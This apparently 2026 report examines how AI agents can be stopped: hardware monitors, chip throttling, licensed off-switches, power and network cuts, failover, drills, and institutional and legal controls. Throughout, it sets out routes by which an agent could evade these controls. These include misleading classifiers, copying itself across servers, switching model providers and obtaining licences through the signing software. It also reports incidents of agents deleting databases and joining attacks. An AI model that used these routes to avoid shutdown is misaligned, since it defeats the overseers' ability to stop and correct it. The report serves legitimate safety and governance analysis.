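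An agent on the server can't edit Sentry as long as BlueField-4 accepts no commands from the server. The agent can still influence what Sentry detects, because it writes the messages that the classifiers read. Text that misleads one language model may mislead another, so the classifiers deserve less trust than the fixed rules. The safety of the rules also depends on the security of the administrator accounts that can change them.

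Sentry also covers only the traffic that passes through it. WWT, a technology reseller, explains that graphics processors (GPUs) in the same rack exchange data without going through a data processing unit. Traffic on InfiniBand, a network that links GPUs for large training runs, doesn't cross BlueField-4 either, although Argus still gathers some information about it. Sentry is therefore much better suited to controlling an agent that calls a finished model than to controlling the training of a new one. It also requires supported hardware, as Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) points out, whereas OpenShell can run on other makers' processors.

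NVIDIA supplies the sandbox, the watchdog and the processors they run on, so a fault in its shared software, or a mistaken assumption by its engineers, could affect both layers. In the strictest of the 61508 Association's arrangements for industrial plants, the control and safety systems often have different suppliers. Guillotine, a 2025 research proposal for a hypervisor (a program that confines other software in virtual machines), goes further than NVIDIA's approach by redesigning the hardware around the model and adding physical means of disconnecting it.

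### Slowing a chip down

An operator who suspects an agent but isn't sure may hesitate to stop it, especially if that would also stop other work on the same machine. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial solution, which is to add GPU circuits that slow down an AI model while it runs.

They compare this idea, called *throttling*, with four existing layers of defence that rest on different assumptions. Safety training and filters depend on the model complying. Access controls depend on people overseeing what an agent does with its permissions. Export controls and chip licences are meant to stop the wrong people from getting chips, so they don't help when an authorised user's own model misbehaves. Shutting down a whole chip makes sense if a threat is certain and severe. Throttling is meant for cases where nobody can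 tell whether the model is dangerous.

Ma and colleagues consider an adversary that is an AI agent, a malicious person, or both. The agent may run any code on the host computer and rewrite the programs that run on the GPU, and the person may physically possess the chip. Ma and colleagues assume that neither can alter the chip's circuits and that software has no interface to the throttle. If a real chip met those conditions, no program could switch the throttle off. Whether a chip met them would depend on how the signal to start or stop throttling reached the circuits.

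The throttle restricts memory instead of arithmetic. A GPU can calculate faster than its main memory can supply numbers, so it keeps recently used data in smaller, faster stores. The *L2 cache* serves the whole chip, and each core also has a small *shared memory*. Language models use these stores differently in two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt at once and reuses the same data many times. In *decode*, it produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU spends much of this phase waiting for data.

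Ma and colleagues tried ten limits and chose four. One closes part of the L2 cache to new data, and another delays every request to that cache. A third caps how often the cache can reply, and the last restricts how many sections of a core's shared memory programs can use at once. Each reuses a technique that chip designers already know. The table shows the effect of cutting each resource to one-eighth or, for the L2 delay, making it eight times as long.

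| Limit | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode | Added flip-flops | Time to settle in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Little effect in this phase |
| Fewer L2 replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Fewer shared-memory accesses | 63% | 17% | 0 | About 5,000 cycles |

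A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and about 10,000 of them would add almost nothing to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The circuits can change level in a single cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. It takes longest when the cache shrinks, because the circuit leaves existing data in the closed part until new data displaces it elsewhere. The delay of 80,000 cycles lasts about 57 microseconds at the modelled chip's speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second. Ma and colleagues give about 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error, but either delay is short compared with most AI workloads.

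No single limit works well in both phases. The delay that cuts decode speed by 80% barely affects prefill, while the smaller cache slows prefill sharply but barely affects decode. The best choice also depends on how many requests the model handles together. A controller would therefore have to detect what kind of work the chip was doing or apply several limits at once. In most pairs, the second limit adds less than it would on its own, because the first has already created the main bottleneck. In a few pairs, the limits reinforce each other, as a smaller L2 cache and slower main memory do during prefill.

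Throttling memory also slows other work on the chip less than switching off whole cores does. Ma and colleagues tested six ordinary programs, including scientific computing and graphics, and found that the memory limits generally slowed them far less than they slowed the language model. One scientific program that relies heavily on shared memory was an exception. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything.

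All these performance losses come from AccelSim, a simulator set up to resemble NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip now several generations old. Ma and colleagues simulated the main calculations of three language models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and added up the times to estimate the effect on a full model. They expect the same trends on newer chips, though the exact losses may differ. They also argue that a model couldn't regain much speed by rewriting its GPU programs, because the simulated programs already adapt well to scarce resources. This is plausible, but nobody will know until someone tries writing programs specifically for a throttled chip.

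A throttled model does the same work more slowly. If it loses 80% of its speed, a one-hour task takes five hours, which gives an operator four more hours to investigate. But a destructive command that would have taken two seconds to write still takes only ten. Throttling is therefore more useful against long projects, such as searching a large network for weaknesses, than against a single bad action. If the model can use other, unthrottled chips, it may lose little time even on a long project.

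Ma and colleagues deliberately leave detection to others. They suggest that a chip might one day classify a model's behaviour internally, but this depends on progress in interpreting what models compute. Alternatively, an outside authority could send the chip a signed order to slow down. If an adversary blocked that order, the chip would continue at full speed, just as a shutdown valve that needs electricity to close stays open when the power fails. A designer could instead make the chip run slowly unless it keeps receiving permission to run fast.

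### Allowances that run out

Licensing applies this reversed arrangement to the whole chip. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead-man's switch. The chip works only while it has an allowance, which an outside authoriser has to renew.

A renewal takes four steps:

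1. The chip generates a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
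4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

An attacker who reads the public key off the chip still can't forge a licence, because that key can only check signatures. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so cutting the power cancels whatever remained. The chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the authoriser, since somebody could carry the nonce and the licence between them on a storage device.

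Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and holds an allowance of 10²¹. At full load, the allowance lasts

10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

This is also the longest a chip at full load can keep running after the authoriser refuses to renew its allowance. It runs that long only if it received its allowance just before the refusal. If it had already used half the allowance, it stops after 5.8 days.

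The allowance limits work, not time, so a chip that runs at a tenth of its full speed can continue for 116 days. Limiting time would require a clock that the chip's owner can't slow down or reset. The authoriser also has to prevent owners from saving up licences. In Petrie's description, each valid licence adds to the allowance, so a chip given three before using any could run for almost 35 days at full load. A maximum built into the counter would prevent this.

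| Allowance (operations) | Longest run at full load | Longest run at a tenth of full load |
|---|---|---|
| 8.64 × 10¹⁹ | 1 day | 10 days |
| 6.05 × 10²⁰ | 7 days | 70 days |
| 10²¹ | 11.6 days | 116 days |

A smaller allowance stops the chips sooner but makes an accidental stop more likely. If the allowance lasts one day and the connection to the authoriser fails for two, every busy chip stops. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to give people time to restore the connection or deliver licences some other way. A misbehaving AI system could then also keep working for days. A model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token could write 5 billion tokens with an allowance of 10²¹ operations. Ten thousand chips with that allowance could perform another 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

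Licensing is therefore a poor emergency stop but a good way to ensure that a refusal eventually takes effect. The chip checks only whether it has a valid licence, not what program it is running. The authoriser has to get information about dangerous behaviour from another source, and the AI system might influence that information. Once the authoriser refuses a new licence, though, software on the chip can't refill the counter, and interfering with the connection only stops the system from receiving more licences.

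### Thousands of locks on one chip

The quickest way to introduce such licences would be through *firmware*, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. Petrie proposed a firmware version in earlier work, using security hardware already in chips. But an attacker with good equipment might have to defeat only one mechanism to unlock the chip.

Petrie's newer design puts thousands of small *security blocks* on each chip. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and keeps its own allowance. It also does a small but essential part of the chip's regular work, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block without an allowance stops doing that work, and the chip's results become useless. Attackers usually need to find only one weakness in a computer system, but here they have to get past blocks throughout the chip without damaging the logic they contain.

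Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of defeating any one block and must defeat all 10,000 blocks on a chip. If the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating every block is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. But identical blocks are not independent, because a flaw in their shared design, or a stolen key that all of them accept, would defeat 10,000 blocks as easily as one.

Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some could use different methods of checking signatures, including methods that should withstand quantum computers, and others could replace the random number with a counter. One kind uses no cryptography and instead shares a list of 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser. For each licence, the block requests 50 of them. After about 100 monthly licences over five to eight years of use, an eavesdropper would know at most half the list. Petrie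 estimates that guessing the unknown bits in a typical request would then take about a year at one guess a second. An attacker who could wait for a request with fewer unknown bits would need less time.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and a whole block would need roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100. Reliability may be a bigger problem. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would lose at least one. A manufacturer could add spare circuits inside each block, but they would have to be designed so that they don't make the block easier for attackers to bypass.

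Software can still affect licensing in two ways. First, it can run the circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip, so Petrie treats everything outside a block as untrustworthy. Tampering with these circuits can keep licences from arriving but can't create a valid one. Second, software determines which parts of the chip a program uses. A program could run without a licence if some useful path through the chip avoided every block. Complete mediation therefore requires a block on every useful path, and Petrie calls for an audit of the chip's layout to check this.

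Petrie's paper describes a design for future chips. Engineers have already built or designed compact versions of the design's main components, such as the random number generator and the signature checker, but this is much weaker evidence than a finished chip that outsiders have tried to unlock.

### Keys, vendors and governments

An off-switch gives power to whoever controls it. If one government held the signing key, it could stop chips in another country's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute. A vendor could do the same to a customer in a payment dispute. Petrie accepts that the design must prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work, steal data or alter results. An audit of the circuits can address data theft and altered results, but it can't prevent an authoriser from unfairly withholding a licence, because the mechanism is designed to let authorisers withhold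 licences.

Petrie's answer is to require several independent parties to sign each licence, which also makes theft harder. If *k* of *n* parties have to sign, a thief needs *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties can stop every chip by refusing. Raising *k* therefore makes theft harder but lets fewer parties force a stop. With three signatures out of five, a thief needs three keys and three parties can force a stop. Requiring all five makes theft much harder, but any one party can then halt the chips alone. No choice of *k* protects fully against both theft and a forced stop, so the number depends on which danger people fear more and on what the law allows the parties to do with their keys.

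The keys are also a single point of failure. If someone destroyed all of them, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in different places and special hardware that can sign licences without revealing the key. More backups make loss less likely but give a thief more places to try. The matching public key is part of the chip's circuits, which prevents an attacker from swapping in their own key but also makes a stolen key hard to replace. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft.

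If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and each block's licence were renewed twice a day, the system would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. People could not review these individually, so they would set a policy, which software would apply before passing requests to the signing hardware. An AI system that could reach that software might obtain licences without stealing a key. A terminal mechanism on the chip would then depend on an ordinary server elsewhere. Fewer blocks or longer licences would reduce the load, but the signing would probably still be automatic.

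NVIDIA publicly opposed kill switches in its chips in August 2025, arguing that any built-in way to disable a chip remotely would be a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. It distinguished such switches from optional software that the user controls. Sentry, launched a year later, is consistent with that position because the organisation that runs the agents also sets Sentry's rules, whereas an embedded off-switch gives an outsider the final decision.

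NVIDIA's objection is weaker against Petrie's design than against a switch that obeys a remote "off" command, because Petrie's design has no such command for an attacker to forge. But an attacker who disrupts the authoriser for long enough can still stop every chip that depends on it. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the off-switch is for. A company that wants to restrain its own agents can keep the controls itself, as Sentry allows, but a government that doesn't trust the chip's owner can't rely on controls the owner can change. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in customers not fearing a remote shutdown, because it sells the chips.

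### People with physical access

A control that software can't bypass may still fail if someone tampers with the chip in a laboratory. The two research designs assume different adversaries. Ma and colleagues assume a human adversary who has the chip but can't change its circuits. Petrie's main adversary is a secret project with a billion dollars and expert staff, and a more ambitious version of the threat model includes a state that openly tries to unlock its chips.

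Such attackers could disturb a chip's power supply just as the chip checks a licence, or edit its circuits with a beam of charged particles. Petrie replies that the transistors on modern AI chips are too small for most such tools to edit accurately, and that an attacker would have to repeat the work thousands of times on every chip. Placing the security circuits right beside the essential ones makes each edit riskier. Someone could also add a hidden bypass during manufacturing, so inspectors would have to take sample chips apart and compare them with the approved design.

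The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it can succeed even if a skilled team unlocks a few. That fits Petrie's concern with large AI projects, but it gives less assurance against an AI system that needs only a few chips to keep running. An AI system can't edit a circuit by itself, but it may be able to hire or persuade people who can. For a system that needs few chips, the relevant measure is the effort needed to unlock one useful machine.

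### Chips already in use

These circuits cannot be added to a chip after manufacture, so throttling and embedded off-switches would have to wait for new designs. Sentry needs servers with BlueField-4. A firmware update could add licences to some existing chips if they have suitable security hardware and their owners install it. Owners who want to avoid the control have a reason not to install the update.

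Replacing old chips would reduce the problem gradually. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had an off-switch, the old chips would still make up an eighth of the total after three years, and their number would fall only as they wore out. If someone had copied an AI system's weights to machines with these old chips, the system could keep running there after every licensed chip had stopped. To stop it, someone would have to find the machines and cut their power or connections.

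## What does cutting the power or the network stop?

Anyone who can unplug a computer can stop it, whatever chip it contains. USA Today quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that stopping an AI system in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". Staff could cut the power or block internet access. But engineers design data centres to keep working when something fails, and the same precautions can keep an AI system running after someone tries to stop it.

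### From one server to a whole provider

A server that loses power stops calculating almost at once and loses whatever was in its working memory. The files on its disks survive. On the billing server, these include the agent's surrounding program and any tasks the agent has scheduled. Administrators often set servers to restart by themselves when the power returns, whereas a factory machine is not allowed to restart by itself after an emergency stop. To keep the server off, someone has to change that setting or lock the breaker open.

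Data-centre servers usually have two power supplies on separate circuits, and their racks commonly have two power strips, so opening one breaker may not shut a server down. Administrators can switch the outlets on some strips over the network, so an agent with the right password could turn them back on.

Cutting a data centre's grid supply normally doesn't stop its servers. Batteries take over immediately until the generators start, and the generators can run for as long as they have fuel. To stop the servers, staff have to disconnect them from the batteries and generators too, which also stops the work of every other customer in the building.

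A provider with several sites can also move work between them automatically. *Load balancers*, which distribute requests among machines, redirect requests when a site stops responding. *Cluster managers* keep a list of the jobs that should be running and restart a job elsewhere if its machine stops responding. Both respond to a deliberate power cut as they would to a fault, so the cut may only move the agent to another site. Before cutting the power, the operator should therefore take the job off the cluster manager's list and revoke any credential the agent could use to put it back. Staff also need a way to reach the cluster manager that doesn't depend on the network they are about to cut.

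### What has stopped, and what hasn't

Stopping an agent can mean stopping the model's computation, the surrounding program, its access to outside systems, or the effects already under way. A single cut rarely stops all four. If the company disconnects the billing agent from its model, the agent receives no new decisions. But a script that the agent started an hour ago may go on deleting files, because it runs without the model. Cutting the server's network connection won't stop the script either if the files are on the server's own disk.

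| What staff cut | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's processes | The surrounding program | Scheduled tasks, scripts running separately, work on other machines |
| Link to the model | New decisions from that model | Running scripts, and new decisions if the program can reach another model |
| Credentials | New requests that need them | Local work, and sessions that a service has already opened |
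| Server's network | New requests to outside systems | Local scripts, and requests that outside systems have already accepted |
| Server's power | Everything on that server | Work on other machines, and requests already accepted |
| Building's power, with batteries and generators | Everything in the building, including other customers' services | Work that has moved to other sites |
| Provider's model service | All use of models through that provider | Surrounding programs, other providers' models, independent copies |

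Cutting the power or the network undoes almost nothing. A database that loses power halfway through a change normally discards that change when it restarts, but keeps every completed one. If the agent overwrote 500 customer addresses before the cut, somebody has to restore them from a backup.

### A payment already sent

Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system before someone stops it. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop.

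Suppose the billing agent instructs the company's payment service at 10:00 to send €40,000 to the wrong account. The payment service runs on other machines and sends its instructions to the bank in a batch at 10:30. A manager notices the mistake at 10:05 and cuts power to the agent's server. The payment still goes out at 10:30, because the payment service needs nothing more from the agent. The manager could have prevented it by cancelling the instruction in the payment service's queue or closing the queue. After 10:30 the company has to ask the bank to recall the money, and the recall may fail if the recipient has already moved it. If the company used instant payments, there would be no queue and the money could arrive within seconds.

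The power cut can also cause a duplicate payment. If it comes after the payment service accepts the instruction but before the server records the reply, the agent's files will show the task as unfinished, and the agent may send another €40,000 when staff restart it. Designers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference number and having the payment service ignore repeats. Without this safeguard, staff should compare the agent's records with the bank's before restarting anything.

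A company can also make this kind of mistake easier to stop by holding large payments for a fixed time. The hold has to last longer than staff need to notice a problem, decide what to do and cancel the payment. If that usually takes 40 minutes, a 30-minute hold will often be too short. The agent must also be unable to shorten the hold.

### Ninety thousand calls

Many agents working at once can do a great deal during a slow shutdown. If 1,000 agents each make one tool call every ten seconds, together they make 100 calls a second. A shutdown that takes 15 minutes lasts 900 seconds, so the agents make

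100 × 900 = 90,000 calls

before it finishes. This assumes that every agent works until the end. If they stop at a steady rate over the 15 minutes, the total is about 45,000. Most of these calls may only read files, but if one in a thousand does something irreversible, the 90,000 calls include 90 irreversible actions.

Staff can reduce the number of calls agents make by cutting their access to outside systems before shutting down the servers. If all the agents use one gateway and staff close it after 30 seconds, only 3,000 calls get through, even if the servers take another 14 and a half minutes to shut down. Credentials that expire quickly provide a backup, but only if the agents can't renew them. A cybersecurity specialist interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommends such credentials so that agents don't operate "in perpetuity".

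The agents also keep working while people decide whether to stop them. Gulf News reports that OpenAI says staff should respond to its most severe monitoring alerts by pausing the activity, unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. At the rate above, 1,000 agents could make 180,000 calls in that time. The rule sensibly defaults to a pause when staff are uncertain.

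Some damage happens too fast for any person to prevent. In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas says the agent in the PocketOS incident deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. He works for a company that sells physical network isolation, and he proposes disconnecting systems automatically when monitoring software detects a problem. That would have saved the database only if the software had recognised the deletion within those nine seconds. Keeping the backups where the agent's credentials didn't work would have protected them even if nothing had detected the deletion.

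### Cutting the link to the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unintended activity by AI systems. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC advises that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Besides stopping the agent's own process, they may need to restrict network access quickly and interrupt communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends separating the machines that run agents from those that run models, where possible. An operator can then cut off the agents without shutting down a model that other people are using.

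How much a network cut achieves depends on what the agent could reach beforehand. Heaton's *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026) lists the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. At level 1 the agent has unrestricted internet access, and at level 2 it can reach only approved destinations. At level 3 it can reach only the service that runs its model, so closing that one connection cuts the agent off from both its model and the outside world. At level 4 the model runs inside the sandbox and the agent has no external access. This level is the safest for other systems, but there is no outside connection to cut, so the operator has to stop the machine itself.

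Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues that cutting off a model may not stop an agent. He told USA Today that if the program that calls the model loses its connection to OpenAI, it can switch to Anthropic, then to a model from another American company, and finally to a Chinese one. The program may be only 20 to 30 lines long and can run anywhere on the internet, often across several computers. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch works.

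This conclusion applies to a program that nobody can locate and that has working accounts with several providers, but not to the billing agent, because the company knows where the surrounding program runs and can stop it there. A firewall that lets the server reach only one provider would also keep the program from switching to another. Without a model, a 30-line program can only repeat steps that somebody has written. Nguyen's argument does show that an operator who relies on cutting the link to the model has to block every other model too, including any that could run on the agent's own machine.

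### When nobody knows where the system is

Large models already run across several data centres, and Vox suggests that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to every server it could reach. Cutting the power or network locally would still work on each copy, but people would have to find every copy first.

Vermeer studied three technical responses to a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He considered only options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach:

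- A *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse*, which comes from detonating a nuclear weapon far above the ground and can damage electronics over a wide area.
- A shutdown of the global internet.
- The use of *tool AI*, specialised AI systems that would act against the rogue one.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), which summarizes the study, reports that none of these measures would be reliable and all could cause enormous collateral damage. An internet shutdown might involve disrupting the protocols that networks use to exchange traffic. The news site 112.ua reports that the number of cables and the internet's redundancy could make this practically impossible. Even a successful shutdown would leave every copy of the AI running on its own machine, able to reconnect when service returned. It would also cut off many of the people trying to find the copies.

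If responders can identify the machines, they may not need such drastic measures. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible. The NCSC's advice to make agents' traffic easy for outsiders to trace could help, at least with agents whose operators follow it.

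### The cost of pressing the button

An operator with a working switch may still not use it, because shutting down a data centre stops every service in it and the company risks liability and angry customers. Vermeer told USA Today that operators who aren't liable for failing to use a switch are very unlikely to use it, and that using it might not be rational for them.

Suppose a shutdown costs a company €50,000, and a real emergency would cause €1 million of damage if nobody stopped the system. Based on the total damage, a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 5%. But if customers and strangers would bear 80% of the damage, the company would lose only €200,000, so it saves money by waiting until the chance is above 25%.

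Making the company liable for all the damage would bring its threshold back down to 5%. A cheaper stop also helps. If the agent has its own server and staff can process invoices by hand for two days, a stop might cost only €2,000, and the company would have reason to stop the agent at a 1% chance of damage even if it bore only a fifth of that damage. The NCSC's highest level of compute isolation, which Turner describes as dedicated hardware separated from other workloads, therefore makes staff less reluctant to switch the agent off, as well as containing it.

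Some dependence is harder to remove. If a hospital uses an AI system to schedule its operations and no longer employs anyone who can schedule them by hand, a stop could harm patients. Derek Bambauer, another University of Florida law professor, told USA Today that a kill switch could also take away AI's help in defending against cyberattacks. An operator can sometimes limit these losses with a partial stop, such as removing an agent's right to make payments while letting it keep reading invoices.

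### Is "kill switch" the wrong picture?

Lawmakers have proposed requiring AI developers to keep a way to shut their systems down, often called a "kill switch". Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible" today, and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. Shutting down a system may not end all of its activity, because a queued payment could still go through or a job could restart at another site. It could also cut off customers who depend on the service. Gulf News warns that a dashboard that shows no activity could make a problem look finished while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

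These are good reasons to distrust a promise of universal shutdown, but local stops can still be useful. Most organisations need to stop agents they run themselves, on machines they can find and with credentials they issued. For them, the main uncertainty is whether the stop works, which they can test.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. The drill should test agents together, because agents that stop reliably alone may behave differently as a group. The article cites an incident in July in which about 700 agents that were supposed to work separately took part in the same attack.

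The company with the billing agent could run such a drill with a €1 payment to its own account. Staff would order the stop at a random moment after the agent sends the instruction, then check whether the payment arrives. They would also restore the power to check that the agent stays off, and look for its jobs on other machines. They should use the logs of the payment service and the database to time the stop, because the agent can't edit them and its own log may end before its last request takes effect. The drill should include the person who must give the order. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, a software executive says that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". If that person spends 20 minutes looking for a manager to approve the drill, a real stop would probably take at least as long.

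## Can people and institutions hold a control that an AI system cannot influence?

An emergency stop that works in every drill can still fail in an emergency if nobody decides to use it. The only person allowed to press it may not know about the problem, or may expect to lose their job for pressing it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, limit or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide when to use that ability. Institutional control depends on technical control, because people need a working way to stop the system, but technical control alone gives little protection.

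### Four conditions for a separate control

Suppose the company with the billing agent agrees with its bank that, once the day's outgoing payments pass €100,000, the bank will hold any further payment until two named managers confirm it by telephone. The bank has its own information because it adds up the payments in a ledger that neither the company nor the agent can edit. The agreement gives it the authority to refuse. It is independent because it has thousands of other customers and can risk displeasing this one. It has time to act because it checks each payment before sending it.

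The hold would be much weaker if any one of these were missing. If the bank took the day's total from a report that the agent compiles, a report that understated the total would let payments continue past the limit. If the agreement only let the bank send a warning, the payments would still go out. A small bank that earned half its income from the company might be slow to enforce the limit, and a bank that added up the payments overnight would discover the problem after the money had gone.

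Even with all four conditions in place, the agent keeps some influence. It can't prevent the hold, but it may be able to bring about the release by messaging the two managers before the bank calls them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories, governments, investors and companies that use AI to explain publicly who can stop a system. They would require each answer to include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation. They would also accept a statement that the stop has been neither used nor tested in this way. The number should not simply count stops, since frequent stops may mean alert supervision or poor work earlier on. They think the number of decisions that changed after somebody objected is more informative. Three of the four authors work on tools for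 reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if such records became common. The demand for a tested stop is still sound, because an untested stop may fail when it is needed, which is also why refineries test their shutdown valves.

People can lose the time they need to review an AI system without noticing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation of a system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a developer builds a new version every six weeks and its only review team needs eight weeks for each, the backlog grows by one version every 24 weeks. No ratio of the two times proves that a system is safe, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. The developer would therefore also commit in advance to what a review must settle before the next step.

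Even a company with full access to its own systems can be slow to recognise a problem. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised activity by the company's agents, but they understood its significance only after an audit in July.

### Developers that stop themselves

The simplest arrangement is a developer's promise to stop itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that a February revision dropped the pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

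A serious argument for the change is that, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, each company can slow its own work but not anyone else's, so a company that pauses alone may lose its position without making the world safer. But the new condition makes a pause depend on how far behind competitors are, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. Anthropic could make the change because it wrote the rule, applied it to itself and needed nobody's consent to revise it.

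Developers did stop some of their own work later that year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

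These pauses are good evidence that people inside the companies can stop expensive work. There is no similar evidence yet for the bills described below. But the pauses came after incidents, and the company that paused decided when it was safe to resume, with no outsider able to extend a pause that ended too early.

The White House accord of 29 September changes little about this arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who finds a problem can tell the board, but the company still decides what to do about it.

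### An outsider in the building

Anthropic committed in September to giving independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who work in the building can learn much more than they would from a finished report, because they can read internal records and talk to engineers instead of relying on what the company chose to include.

Anthropic compared its plan, which gives evaluators a desk and the right to publish, to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three features the plan lacks. The bank can't stop a supervisor's pay. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in steps that everyone knows beforehand. As a last step, the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

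They would therefore pay evaluators from a pooled fund administered by an independent body. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive would be able to block a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing,
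- releasing a model above a stated level of capability,
- letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox.

A developer could grant the power by contract, so no new law would be needed at first. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks had a similar arrangement through their clearing house, which examined members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. But a contract is weakest when a stop would harm the developer most, since the developer might withdraw or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision will need legislation.

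### Stops that a government can order

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

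The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would create one. It covers systems whose training used computing worth more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to make rules within 90 days that require such a company to be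 able to:

- stop the model from producing output,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use,
- shut the system down.

The company would have 15 days to report a *covered incident*. This includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. If the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, from suspending accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm its compliance, which the department would verify.

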